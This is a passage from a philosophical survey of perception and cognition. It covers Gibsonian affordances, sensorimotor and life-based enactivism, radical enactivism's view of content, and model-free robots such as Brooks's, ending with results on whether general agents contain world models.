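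A fielder also can't use the running rule to tell whether a ball is worth running for, because that depends on how fast the fielder can run. In *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017) found that people don't judge whether they can catch a ball by the optical acceleration that the rule uses. Gibson would have called catchability an affordance, a possibility for action that the environment offers to an agent with a given body.

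*The Theory of Affordances* by Gibson explains that a surface affords support if it is roughly level, flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. A pond surface therefore supports a water bug but not a person. Similarly, a five-inch cube affords grasping to a human hand, but a ten-inch cube doesn't. Gibson proposed that people ordinarily see what things afford rather than their separate qualities, such as colour and size, although they can attend to those qualities if asked.

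William Warren's *Perceiving affordances* (1984) tested this idea with stairs, in three experiments that varied the height of the steps relative to people's leg length. The highest step that people judged they could climb matched the limit predicted by a mechanical model of the leg, and they preferred the height that measurements of energy use predicted would take the least effort. OUHSC's *Climbability* gives the limit as 88% of leg length, which Warren measured as standing height minus sitting height. Someone with 80-centimetre legs should therefore judge that they can climb a step of up to about 70 centimetres, and someone with 95-centimetre legs a step of up to about 84.

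The study shows that people judge steps in proportion to their own bodies, but it doesn't show that they do so directly. They could estimate a step's height in centimetres and then compare it with the length of their legs. They could also skip the centimetres by using the horizon, which gives the step's height as a fraction of eye height. Taller people usually have longer legs, so this fraction roughly indicates how high the step is relative to their legs.

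Affordances make what an animal perceives depend on its body without making it subjective. One of these people can climb a 75-centimetre step and the other can't, but they don't disagree about the step, and each could work out what the other can climb. So the stair study shows that people's bodies affect which facts about a step matter to them, and perhaps which facts they notice without effort. It doesn't show that different bodies give people incompatible knowledge of the world.

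### When does "picking up" explain anything?

In *How direct is visual perception?*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn (1981) argued that Gibson had avoided the hard questions by choosing convenient words. They ask how people see that something is a shoe. All shoes, and only shoes, have the property of being a shoe, so one could say that people pick up that invariant. One could also say that an art expert who recognises a genuine Leonardo picks up the property of having been painted by Leonardo. This sort of explanation fits every successful perception, so it doesn't explain how any of them happens.

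Gibson therefore needs to limit what perceivers can pick up. He could allow only properties of light, but then he must explain how the viewer gets from the light to the shoe, which Fodor and Pylyshyn think requires inference. Or he could allow only "ecological" properties of the environment, such as texture, shape and affordances. Gibson gives examples of these, but his only test for them is that animals can perceive them, so the explanation is still circular.

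Alternatively, Gibson could allow only properties that figure in scientific laws about light and surfaces. One such law might connect a certain kind of break in the optic array with the edge of one surface in front of another. This restriction gives the theory content, but it is hard to imagine a law that connects the light from a painting with its having been painted by Leonardo.

Ecological psychologists replied that they are looking for laws of this kind, and that whether the light specifies a given affordance is a question for experiment. They added that Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking about perception that ends in a judgement, such as deciding that something is a shoe. Someone writing at a desk, by contrast, continually adjusts their posture to the chair, the paper and the pen, mostly without judging anything. The ecological psychologists also denied that viewers see the light first and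 work out the objects from it. They thought an animal sees the ground as directly as it runs on it, with nothing in between.

The reply works best for skills like steering and catching. If a bee's flight muscles respond to the difference in image speed between its eyes, it will fly down the middle of the corridor without having to infer anything. But if the theory is limited to laws, it doesn't explain how people recognise shoes and paintings by looking. This is a serious gap because Gibson offered the theory as the basis for a new theory of cognition in general.

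### Movement as a means

Gibson's theory leaves open whether the perceiver has to do the moving. Time-to-contact is the same whether a person walks towards a wall, falls towards it or stands still while it slides towards them. Gibson wrote that vision registers locomotion whether it is "active or passive".

Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, conclude that movement can have a merely instrumental role in the theory, as one of several ways to produce the flow. They acknowledge that ecological psychologists often give action a larger role. But if the invariants fully explain perception, someone who explores an object should perceive it no differently from someone who undergoes exactly the same sensory changes without controlling them.

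## Sensorimotor enactivism: perceiving as a skill

Gibson's theory explains what an animal can learn by moving, but it doesn't require the animal to do the moving itself. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, O'Regan and Noë (2001) give the perceiver's own activity a larger role. They hold that seeing is exploring the world with practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensory input changes when one moves. Noë's model for perception in general is a blind person tapping their way around a cluttered room, finding out what is there a little at a time by skilful probing.

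### Different senses, different laws

The psychologist O'Regan and the philosopher Noë wanted to explain why seeing feels different from hearing. In 1838, the physiologist Johannes Müller had argued that sensations differ because different nerves carry them. They object that this doesn't explain why activity in one nerve feels like seeing and activity in another like hearing. They compare the brain to engineers steering an underwater vessel after a sea monster has mixed up its cables. The engineers can't tell from a flashing light which sensor it belongs to, but they can find out by pulling levers and watching what changes.

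Turning the eyes shifts the image on the retina, walking forward makes it expand, and blinking blanks it out. Sound doesn't change in any of these ways, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound's arrival at the two ears, and moving towards the source makes the sound louder. According to sensorimotor enactivism, vision and hearing are different senses because different laws link movement to sensory input in each, not because of anything special about the nerves.

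Other laws depend on the object. When the eye moves along a very long straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors, but when the eye moves off the line, the pattern of stimulation changes. This would be true even if the fibres of the optic nerve were in a random order. A brain could therefore detect that a line is straight even if nothing inside the brain were arranged in a straight line.

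Depth also has its own law. Suppose two points lie straight ahead, one a metre away and the other ten metres away. If the eye turns 5 degrees, both images shift by about 5 degrees. If the head moves 6 centimetres sideways instead, each point's direction changes by an angle that depends on its distance:

shift = arctan (sideways movement / distance)

The near point shifts by about 3.4 degrees and the far one by about 0.34. In a photograph of the scene held a metre away, both points would shift by about 3.4 degrees, because they are on the same sheet of paper.

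According to the theory, a perceiver who has mastered this difference perceives depth. Part of seeing the near point as near is being ready for its image to shift a lot when the head moves, but no more than the rest of the scene when the eye turns. Inferential theorists treat the same shift as evidence of distance, so the geometry alone can't decide between the two theories.

This mastery is practical, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Few people could describe how the image of a room changes as they turn their heads, but they notice the distortion when they first wear new glasses. O'Regan and Noë say that awareness also requires using what is perceived in thought, speech or planning. A driver deep in conversation may respond correctly to the car in front without noticing that it is red, because the driver is not using the colour in any of these ways.

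They deny that there is any further feeling left to explain. In their example, what it is like to drive a Porsche consists in how the car accelerates and corners, and in the driver's confident grasp of how it will respond. There is no extra Porsche sensation, and they think there is no extra sensation of red either. Many philosophers would reply that the theory at best explains what people experience, not why they experience anything.

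### The world as an outside memory

People usually feel that they see a whole scene in detail at once. O'Regan and Noë argue that this feeling doesn't require a detailed picture in the brain, because the details are in the world and people can get them by moving their eyes. In the same way, a refrigerator light seems to be always on because it is on whenever anyone opens the door to check.

This idea led O'Regan and other psychologists to experiments on change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in plain view. Viewers look at a picture in which something keeps changing, such as a large object that appears and disappears. The sudden change would normally attract their attention, but the experimenters prevent this by making the whole picture flicker at the same moment, or by adding a few blotches elsewhere, like mud on a windscreen. Many viewers then struggle to find the change,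 sometimes even while looking straight at it, although it is obvious once they know what it is.

Change blindness could occur because viewers have no detailed picture of the earlier scene to compare with the new one, or because they have one and fail to make the comparison. In a commentary published with the paper, the philosopher Justin Broackes points out that someone can study two drawings on a cereal packet, see the car in one and the wall in the other, and still miss the difference. Other commentators cited evidence that people retain an object's position, orientation and shape from one glance to the next. O'Regan and Noë accept that the brain stores such information and that change blindness doesn't prove their theory, but they think the theory gains some support from having led them to predict the effect.

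Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people who searched the same display for one target after another, up to 350 times, did not get any faster. Yet people who had memorised a display searched it faster from memory than when it was in front of them. So people can store a simple scene, but they tend not to use what they have stored when they can look instead.

O'Regan and Noë use "see" in two senses here. They write that people really see only what they attend to, but also that people see the whole scene, because they can shift their eyes or attention to any part of it. They need this wider sense to avoid concluding that the rich visual world is an illusion. *Beyond the Grand Illusion* defends this position by arguing that people can perceive a detailed environment without representing it in detail.

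### The back of the tomato

In *Action in Perception* (2004), Noë extends this explanation to things out of sight, such as the back of a tomato. He thinks the back seems present because the viewer has a practical understanding that moving around the tomato would bring it into view. With his predictive account of the tomato, Seth tried to explain how a brain could have this understanding.

Access can't be the whole explanation. Someone can also bring the book in the next room into view by walking there, but it doesn't seem visually present. In their reply to commentators, O'Regan and Noë name two further features of perceptual contact. Bodiliness means that moving one's body changes the input from the object, and grabbiness means that a sudden change in the object attracts one's attention. The book in the next room has neither, whereas a book on the table has both, since blinking or leaning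 changes how it stimulates the eyes, and if it suddenly moved, the viewer would look at it.

The back of the tomato is an intermediate case. Leaning over brings some of it into view, but a fly landing there would go unnoticed. This fits their remark that people have the impression of seeing, or "almost" seeing, a partly hidden object. On this account, presence comes in degrees. That makes the account more plausible, but also harder to test without a way to measure how present something seems.

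### Seeing red

Colour is a harder case, because seeing red doesn't feel like doing anything. O'Regan and Noë reply that the input from a red patch changes in a characteristic way when the eye moves off it. A yellowish pigment over the centre of the retina absorbs up to half of the short-wavelength light, and the colour-sensitive cones become sparse towards the edge. The input also changes when someone tilts a red surface so that it reflects more sunlight and less blue light from the sky. On this theory, seeing red is exercising practical knowledge of such changes.

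Red-green colour blindness provides some support for this view. People who lack one of the three kinds of cone confuse certain reds and greens in controlled tests, but can often tell them apart well in daily life, when they can use what they know about objects and see how a moving surface changes the light. Broackes, who has a colour-vision deficiency, says that red and green look different to him.

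In 2006, David Philipona and O'Regan tested a version of the idea about surfaces and light. They described any light by three numbers, one for its effect on each of the three kinds of cone. For each of a large set of coloured chips, they calculated how the chip converts the numbers for the incoming light into those for the reflected light. Changing the incoming light can change the reflected light in three independent ways for most chips, but in only, or almost only, one or two ways for a few. For example, if a surface reflected only a narrow band of long wavelengths, the amount of light it reflected would vary under different lamps, but the proportions of the three numbers would hardly change. The chips that behaved most simply were certain reds, yellows, greens and blues, which closely matched the chips that speakers of 110 languages had picked as the best examples of their colour words.

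This may explain why some colours seem more basic than others. But the calculation doesn't involve any movement by the viewer, who could sit still while someone else changed the lamp. It gives much stronger support to the claim that colours reflect laws about surfaces and light than to the claim that seeing them is a skill.

The 2001 paper also predicted that eye movements can affect how colours look. Suppose a computer makes a patch red whenever someone looks straight at it, and green whenever they look away. After enough practice, red in the centre of vision and green at the edge should come to look like the same colour. In a related 2006 experiment by Aline Bompas and O'Regan, people looked back and forth for 40 minutes between a red patch on the left and a green patch on the right. Afterwards, two yellow patches in the same positions looked alike only if the left one was slightly redder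 and the right one slightly greener. The effect did not occur when people kept their eyes still during the training.

So how a colour looks can depend on which eye movements have accompanied which colour changes. But red and green did not come to look the same, and an inferential theorist can also explain the small shift. The brain may have learned to expect more red after a leftward glance and corrected for it.

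### Four kinds of contingency

"Sensorimotor contingency" can refer to what would happen if an agent moved in any possible way, or only to what happens when it behaves as it usually does. *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) distinguishes four meanings and illustrates three of them with a simulated agent that moves left and right along a line. The agent's single sensor measures how close it is to the surface directly in front of it, and its task is to approach narrow bell-shaped bumps and avoid wide ones. It can't tell whether a bump is narrow or wide from one reading, because the bumps also vary in height and position. The researchers used artificial evolution to adjust the agent's small neural network until it could do the task.

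The sensorimotor environment is the set of sensory changes that would follow from every possible movement, whatever the agent actually does. This agent's network receives the rate at which the sensor reading changes:

rate of change = slope of the bump × speed of the agent

If two bumps are equally high but one is half as wide, the narrow one is twice as steep at corresponding points, so moving over it at the same speed produces twice the signal. Agents with the same body in the same place have the same sensorimotor environment.

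The sensorimotor habitat is the set of paths the agent can follow when its own network controls its movements. If *s* is the sensor reading and *m* the motor command, the environment concerns ∂s/∂m, the effect of changing *m* freely while everything else stays fixed. The habitat concerns ds/dm when *m* depends on the agent's internal state, and therefore on what it has sensed. For any constant input, this agent's network settles on a speed of about 0.6 in one direction or 0.2 in the other, never on zero, so the agent can stay near a bump only by moving back and forth.

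A sensorimotor coordination is a reliable pattern within the habitat that helps the agent do a task. At a narrow bump, the agent swings back and forth unevenly, gradually approaches the peak and stays close to it. At a wide bump, the signal is too weak to keep this cycle going, and the agent moves away. The network is always heading towards one of two steady speeds, but the agent's movement changes the input before the network reaches either, so the back-and-forth rhythm doesn't come from the network alone.

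A sensorimotor strategy is a way of organising coordinations that the agent uses because it is better by some standard, such as speed or accuracy. The simulated agent is too simple to illustrate this, but a worker who sorts thousands of sponges a day into soft and hard might squeeze each one once to save time, or several times to make fewer mistakes.

Most of O'Regan and Noë's examples concern only the sensorimotor environment, as does the law about depth. They describe what would happen if someone moved, but not why the person makes that movement. Buhrmann and colleagues ask why people squeeze sponges and stroke tables rather than stroke sponges and squeeze tables. They answer that perception guides movement as much as movement shapes perception. The model shows how an agent can tell shapes apart through a pattern that its network and surroundings produce together. It can't show that experience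 consists in such patterns, since we have no reason to think this agent experiences anything.

### Cause or constituent?

The philosopher Ned Block argues that the theory mistakes causes of experience for parts of it. Moving may affect the brain, and the brain may produce the experience by itself. In his commentary on O'Regan and Noë's paper, he imagines someone almost completely blind and so paralysed that they can do little more than blink. So few visual contingencies would remain that a programmer could write them into a laptop. If experience consisted in these relations between input and output, the laptop would have the same experience as the person, but Block thinks this is clearly false.

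O'Regan and Noë reply that experience consists in using one's mastery of the contingencies, not in the contingencies themselves. A laptop has no body and so no practical familiarity with moving one. They add that someone who has just put on reversing goggles and someone who has adapted to them have the same input-output relations but different experiences. This reply answers the laptop objection but not the general one, because the mastery could be a state of the brain. Prinz (2006) examined seven lines of evidence in Noë's book and also concluded that the relation between vision and action is causal, not constitutive.

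O'Regan and Noë argue that seeing, like dancing with a partner, takes more than a brain. A dancer needs a brain, but what happens in that brain isn't the dance unless the partner responds. In their view, seeing similarly requires eyes and surroundings that respond to exploration.

Dreams are a problem for this comparison, because a dreamer lies still with closed eyes yet seems to see things. O'Regan and Noë point out that a picture-like dream or mental image doesn't require a picture in the brain, just as a computer doesn't need tiny letters inside it to display letters on a screen. They also suggest that dreams are less stable than waking vision. The writing on a dreamt sign may change each time the dreamer looks at it, because there is no real sign to look back at.

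Their main reply is that experience requires knowing how movement would change sensory input, but doesn't require moving at the time. Dreamers still have this knowledge. So do people who become paralysed, provided they once had some control over what they saw. Past movement is then an enabling condition for experience, and only the knowledge is constitutive of it.

They concede a great deal in this reply. In the original paper, they said that no neural state is sufficient for experience, but here they accept that brain activity is sufficient for the experiences in a dream. Block can then ask why it isn't also sufficient when the dreamer wakes up. They could answer that seeing requires contact with real things, as dancing with a partner requires a partner. That is a reasonable account of seeing, but it leaves open whether the experience itself extends beyond the brain.

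### How much bodily detail matters

Clark and the philosopher Josefa Toribio make a different objection, accusing the theory of "sensorimotor chauvinism". They imagine a creature whose eyes jump from point to point slightly faster than ours. Some of its sensorimotor contingencies would differ from ours, but there seems to be no reason to assume the world would look different to it. They suspect that conscious vision is tied less to the fine control of movement than to memory, reasoning and planning, partly because of evidence that the brain has one visual pathway for controlling movement and another for these other functions.

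O'Regan and Noë reply that creatures can share contingencies at a coarse level while differing at a finer one, which is why they think blind people who receive camera images through the skin have a kind of sight. But they also insist that physical differences between bodies make some difference to experience, and so they accept much of what Clark and Toribio object to. If the creature with faster eyes could never notice or report the difference in experience, it is hard to see what evidence there could be for it.

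In *Pressing the Flesh*, Clark finds the same tension in embodied theories generally. According to some, the fine details of a creature's body help to determine what kind of mind it has. According to others, the body is one of several equal contributors, along with the brain and the world, so creatures with rather different bodies could have the same kind of mind if differences in their brains or surroundings compensated.

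### Is the knowledge a representation?

In O'Regan and Noë's theory, the outside world "serves as its own, external, representation". Yet perceivers have to know the laws of sensorimotor contingency, and several commentators asked how they could know these laws without representing them. O'Regan and Noë agree that something must represent the laws. But they deny that vision works by building a detailed model of the scene, or that having such a model would be enough for seeing. They point out that everyone with working eyes has a detailed image on each retina, but having that image doesn't make anyone see, because seeing depends on how the perceiver uses it.

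This concession is hard to avoid even if the knowledge is practical. A skill such as balancing on a bicycle is good or bad rather than true or false, but perceivers also have expectations that can be incorrect. For example, a person may expect a tomato to have a back, then walk round it and find that someone has cut it in half. If that expectation is an internal state, it meets the usual definition of a representation. The theory therefore rejects the inner picture of the scene but still relies on representation, which is why Seth could combine it with predictive processing. An enactivist who wants to do without representations in basic perception needs another explanation of how the perceiver is ready for what movement will reveal.

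## Life-based and radical enactivism: cognition without internal models

Life-based enactivism tries to explain why a perceiver has reasons to look around, which sensorimotor enactivism takes for granted. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced it in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), where they denied that cognition consists of building internal models of a ready-made world. In their view, organism and environment specify each other. An animal's body and way of life determine which features of its surroundings matter to it, and the animal changes those surroundings by living in them. In *The enactive approach* (2012), Di Paolo and Thompson name autonomy as the main concept that separates enactivism from other embodied theories. A living body is autonomous because its own activity keeps it distinct from its surroundings.

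### A bacterium and its sugar

A bacterium uses sugar to make enzymes and a membrane. The enzymes drive the reactions that make the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together so that the reactions can continue. In the 1970s, Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called this self-production autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own parts, including the boundary around it. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

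The boundary of a self-maintaining system can extend beyond the skin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* gives the example of insects and spiders that breathe underwater from an air bubble trapped in the hairs on their abdomens. As the animal uses up the oxygen, more flows in from the water. Some enactivists count the bubble as part of the system.

A cell is either autopoietic, meaning that it keeps producing itself, or dead, so autopoiesis can't explain why more sugar is better for the cell than less. Di Paolo (2005) therefore added adaptivity in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. An adaptive system can tell whether a change is moving it towards or away from the limits of survival, and can counteract the dangerous changes in time. Thompson (2011) agrees that self-production without adaptivity isn't enough to give an organism purposes.

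The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. When the sugar concentration is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so it swims for longer towards the sugar than away from it. Enactivists call this sense-making, meaning that an organism regulates its relation to its surroundings according to how they affect its survival. Sucrose is food only because some organisms can live on it, although its chemical structure doesn't depend on them.

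Real bacteria fit this description imperfectly. In 1969, the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use, and ignores some that it can. Its receptors respond to particular molecules, largely regardless of whether those molecules are feeding the cell. Natural selection presumably favoured the receptors because they usually led the bacterium's ancestors to food, but adaptivity requires the cell itself to respond to whether its condition is improving. Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Di Paolo later simulated a bacterium whose metabolism controls its tumbling directly, and some real bacteria swim partly according to their energy supply. So sense-making describes some of what bacteria do, but probably not the textbook case of swimming guided by receptors.

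Enactivists also describe living things as caring about, evaluating and interpreting their surroundings. This is plausible for bacteria if it only means that they regulate themselves in ways that keep them alive, but that explains little about human thought. Any stronger meaning is hard to believe of bacteria. The philosopher Mog Stapleton points out that life-based enactivists need not hold that bacteria experience the value of things around them, and Tom Froese and Di Paolo accept that the theory needs to distinguish different kinds of sense-making.

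### Does an organism make its world?

Varela, Thompson and Rosch wrote that organisms "bring forth" their worlds. This sounds like idealism, the view that the world's existence depends on minds. But their own account seems to require a world that existed before organisms, since there had to be chemicals before anything could live on them.

Enactivists answer partly by distinguishing an organism's environment from the physical world. They cite the biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, who accept that volcanoes erupt whether or not anything is alive, but hold that an organism's environment consists only of the conditions that matter to it. Gravity matters to a dog, for example, but a bacterium is so small that the random jostling of molecules affects it more. Organisms also change their environments physically, as plants do when their roots release acids that alter the soil and help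 them absorb nutrients. A realist can accept all of this, because whether sugar feeds a bacterium depends on the bacterium but not on what anyone thinks.

Colour is a harder case. Varela, Thompson and Rosch held that colours depend on both perceivers and the surrounding world. Thompson, Palacios and Varela (1992), in *Ways of coloring*, defend this view by comparing the colour vision of different species. People have three kinds of cone, but pigeons have at least one more, which lets them see ultraviolet light. Suppose two petals have the same effect on each kind of human cone but reflect different amounts of ultraviolet light. They look the same colour to a person and different colours to a pigeon, and there seems to be no reason to call either perceiver wrong. Legg (2024), in *Your world is different from a pigeon's*, points out that many real flowers have patterns that pigeons can see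 and people can't.

This makes it hard to maintain that each surface has one true colour, which every visual system has the function of detecting. But the petals differ in how much ultraviolet light they reflect whether or not a pigeon is looking, and a person can measure the difference with an instrument. *Color Relationism and Enactive Ontology* (2018) interprets the enactive theory as a form of relationism, on which colours are relations between perceivers and things. One can accept relationism about colour and still be a realist about surfaces and light. Someone who thinks colours belong to objects could reply that people and pigeons group the same surfaces in different but equally objective ways.

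If each species brought forth its own world, it would also be hard to explain how people can study pigeons or cooperate with them. Legg answers with the pragmatist philosopher Charles Peirce's idea that creatures share a reality to the extent that their expectations and actions can agree. A soldier and a carrier pigeon see a gunman differently, but both treat him as dangerous by moving away. This describes what they share without explaining why they agree. The obvious explanation is that bullets injure both, however they perceive the gunman.

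Noë says that perceivers enact the presence of things, but he doesn't think they bring the qualities they perceive into existence. Thompson (2025) compares Noë's idea with bringing forth a world in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*. Varela, Thompson and Rosch went further than Noë by drawing on the Buddhist idea that nothing has a nature wholly of its own. Thompson acknowledges that this seems to conflict with standard scientific realism. It may be defensible, but the examples of bacteria and pigeons do not establish it.

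### Covariation and content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think other enactivists still assume too much. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they reject both the practical knowledge that Noë attributes to perceivers and the meanings that life-based enactivists attribute to bacteria. They argue that basic cognition, such as a frog catching a fly, has no content, meaning that nothing in it is true, false or accurate about the world.

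Hutto and Myin's central argument is that one thing can carry information about another without making a claim about it. The number of rings in a tree trunk covaries with the tree's age, so a forester can use the rings to work out the age. But the rings are not a claim about the age. If the tree fails to add a ring in a drought, the forester may form a false belief, but nothing in the tree is false. They think the same is true of a neuron that fires when a fly is near.

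This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to explain content scientifically. Covariation is a respectable scientific notion, but it doesn't provide anything that could be true or false. A richer notion of information might, but only by already including the content that needed explaining. Hutto and Myin call this the hard problem of content.

Many philosophers try to solve this problem by appealing to biological function. A frog will snap at a small pellet thrown past it. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the frog's neural state has the function of guiding the tongue to food, because that is how such states helped the frog's ancestors survive. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the state has failed to perform its function, and this seems to be the kind of error that tree rings lack. Hutto and Myin accept that the state has a function and has failed, but deny that it is false. A heart that stops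 pumping has also failed, and nobody would call it false. In their view, the frog's activity is directed at flies without representing them.

The comparison with the heart isn't quite fair. The frog's neural state can do its job only by corresponding to where the fly is, and an experimenter could measure how many degrees it is off, which looks very much like inaccuracy. Hutto and Myin can reply that the experimenter, not the frog, compares the state with the fly, and that the frog makes no claim about either. But it isn't obvious that a representation has to involve a claim. Several philosophers think the hard problem of content already has a solution or can be avoided.

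The possibility of error has also troubled other enactivists. According to *Back to representationalism*, a commentary on their work, Palacios and two later colleagues proposed adding a weak form of representation to the enactive theory of colour, partly to account for misrepresentation. Hutto and Myin themselves accept that people have thoughts with content, and think these depend on social practices, especially language, in which people hold one another to standards of truth.

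### Machines without models

Enactivists also look to engineering, because arguments about content don't show that anything can behave intelligently without an internal model. In the 1980s, many robots used sensors to build a map, planned a route on it and then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, instead built robots out of layers that each connected sensors to motors. One layer made the robot avoid obstacles, another made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. All the layers ran at once, and higher ones could override lower ones. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look again whenever it needs to has less use for a stored description, which may be out of date.

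Herbert, a robot built by Brooks's student Jonathan Connell, collected drinks cans from offices. One part of its control system steered the robot until a can was in front of it, but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to reach when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so Herbert would also take a can that someone handed to it. The parts of the control system coordinated through their effects on the robot's body and surroundings, without a shared record of where the can was.

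The philosopher Tim van Gelder drew a similar lesson from the steam governor in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). To keep an engine at a constant speed, a computer could measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction and adjust the valve. James Watt's governor does none of this. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a ball at the end. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine again. At a steady speed, the angle θ between the arms and the spindle satisfies:

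cos θ = g / (l × Ω²)

Here *g* is the acceleration of gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and Ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. With arms 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 34 degrees at 60 turns a minute and 53 degrees at 70.

Van Gelder argued against saying that the angle of the governor's arms represents the engine's speed, because the formula relating the two holds only at a steady speed. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind, and each continuously affects the other. He thought that equations for this mutual influence explain the governor better than talk of representation, and that the same might be true of cognition. The philosopher William Bechtel disagreed, arguing that the angle does stand for the speed because the valve uses it to regulate the engine. Hutto and Myin's argument applies here too, since the angle can covary with the speed without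 being a claim about it. But Bechtel's point is that the machine uses the covariation, and such use also distinguishes the frog's neural state from the rings of a tree.

In 2003, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer published an analysis of a simulated agent that had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. It could move only left and right, and it sensed distance along seven rays. Artificial evolution had shaped its small neural network, as it had for the agent that told narrow bumps from wide ones. The agent first moved under the object and scanned it by moving back and forth, then either stayed beneath it or moved away. By swapping one shape for the other at different points during the fall, Beer found that the agent committed gradually to catching or avoiding. He explained this by the joint dynamics of the network, the body and the falling object.

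A body's shape can also take the place of an internal model. Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, imagines a soft, four-armed relative of the octopus whose only hard part is its beak. The thickest part of each tentacle is as wide as the beak. When the creature pokes a tentacle far enough through a hole for the tip to bend on the other side, this triggers it to pull its whole body through. The hole is always wide enough, although nothing inside the creature calculates its width.

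These examples show that some tasks need less internal modelling than one might think, but they don't show that animals work the same way. By the standards of life-based enactivism, none of the machines is cognitive, because none maintains itself.

### Things that are not there

All these systems respond to something present. In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Clark and Toribio argued that other tasks are "representation-hungry". Someone planning next year's holiday has to think about a place they can't see and events that may never happen. Someone asked to collect everything valuable in a house has to sort objects that may have no physical feature in common. Neither person can do the task simply by looking at the world and responding to what is there.

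Toto, a robot built by Maja Matarić in Brooks's own laboratory, illustrates the problem. It followed walls and recorded landmarks, linking each one to its neighbours. When someone told it to return to a landmark, a signal spread through the links from that landmark, and Toto used the signal to find its way back. This map was very different from the ones Brooks had criticised, because it was part of the system that steered the robot. But it still represented places beyond the range of the robot's sensors, and it would have become wrong if someone had moved a wall.

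Animals without language also deal with absent things. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide peanuts and the worms they prefer. Jays that had learned that worms rot searched for worms after four hours but for peanuts after five days. The experimenters had removed the food, so the birds couldn't have smelled it. This is difficult for Hutto and Myin. They think content depends on human social practices, so they would have to explain the jays' choices without saying that the birds remember what they hid, where and how long ago.

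Jan Degenaar and Myin reply that something's absence doesn't prove that a representation stands in for it, because past experience can change an animal so that it behaves appropriately towards something it can't sense. This must be true in some sense, since the jays' experience did change them. But if the change preserves the food's location and age as separate facts, and the bird combines them to decide where to search, the change seems to function as a representation.

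### A model recovered from behaviour

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) challenge Brooks in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that if an agent is competent at a sufficiently diverse set of goals, an observer can work out a predictive model of its environment from its choices alone.

The theorem assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and always observes which state it is in. The probability that an action leads from one state to another must not change over time. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible.

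Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. An observer gives it a goal that it can achieve either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or by pressing a blue button and then having the door open more than *k* times. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it should press the button whose outcome is more likely. If *k* is 2, it should press blue, because the chance of more than two openings is 62%. If *k* is 3, it should press red, because the chance of at most three is 65%. By seeing the robot switch buttons between these two values of *k*, the observer can infer that the door opens about three times in ten, without looking inside the robot.

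In general, the error in the observer's estimate is at most:

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here *P* is the true probability, *n* is the maximum number of steps in a goal, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If *P* is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of up to 101 steps, and 0.007 for goals of up to 10,001. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though they failed completely at some goals.

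They also prove that an agent that only has to achieve immediate results doesn't need to encode any of these probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the claim that Herbert or the steam governor works without a model, since neither can pursue a wide range of long-term goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't fully observe their environment. The result requires the agent's failure rate to be below one half, since otherwise it could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the hidden states, and an agent can achieve such a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it wouldn't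 need to encode the hidden world.

An agent that can't tell states apart couldn't have learned the probabilities from its own observations. A designer or natural selection would have had to build them into its behaviour, or the agent would have needed outside feedback about whether it had succeeded. So even when an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, the agent may not have learned it by acting and sensing.

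Hutto and Myin can accept the theorem. It shows that a competent agent's choices vary systematically with the probabilities in its environment, but on their view such covariation doesn't amount to content. A huge table listing what to do for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem, even if no part of it stood for the door. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or what it knows about its environment.

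Brooks's position is more vulnerable. He hoped that robots could avoid modelling the world by sensing it when necessary. The theorem implies that an agent with sufficiently general abilities can't avoid modelling it, because the agent's choices have to fit what would happen many steps later, which it can't sense now. Still, the observer recovers the probabilities that one state will follow another when the agent acts. These are close to the practical knowledge of sensorimotor contingencies that O'Regan and Noë attribute to perceivers, and an agent with different actions would need different probabilities. The theorem also takes the list of states and actions as given, whereas life-based enactivists want to explain how an organism comes to have a world divided up in that way.

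## Must a learner move itself?

An animal that walks around a room sees its view change and controls that change. Gibson thought the changing view was enough, so a passenger could learn as much as a walker. Sensorimotor enactivists think the control matters too, at least while the perceiver is learning. To test this, an experimenter needs two learners who see the same things while only one decides where to go.

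### Two kittens on a carousel

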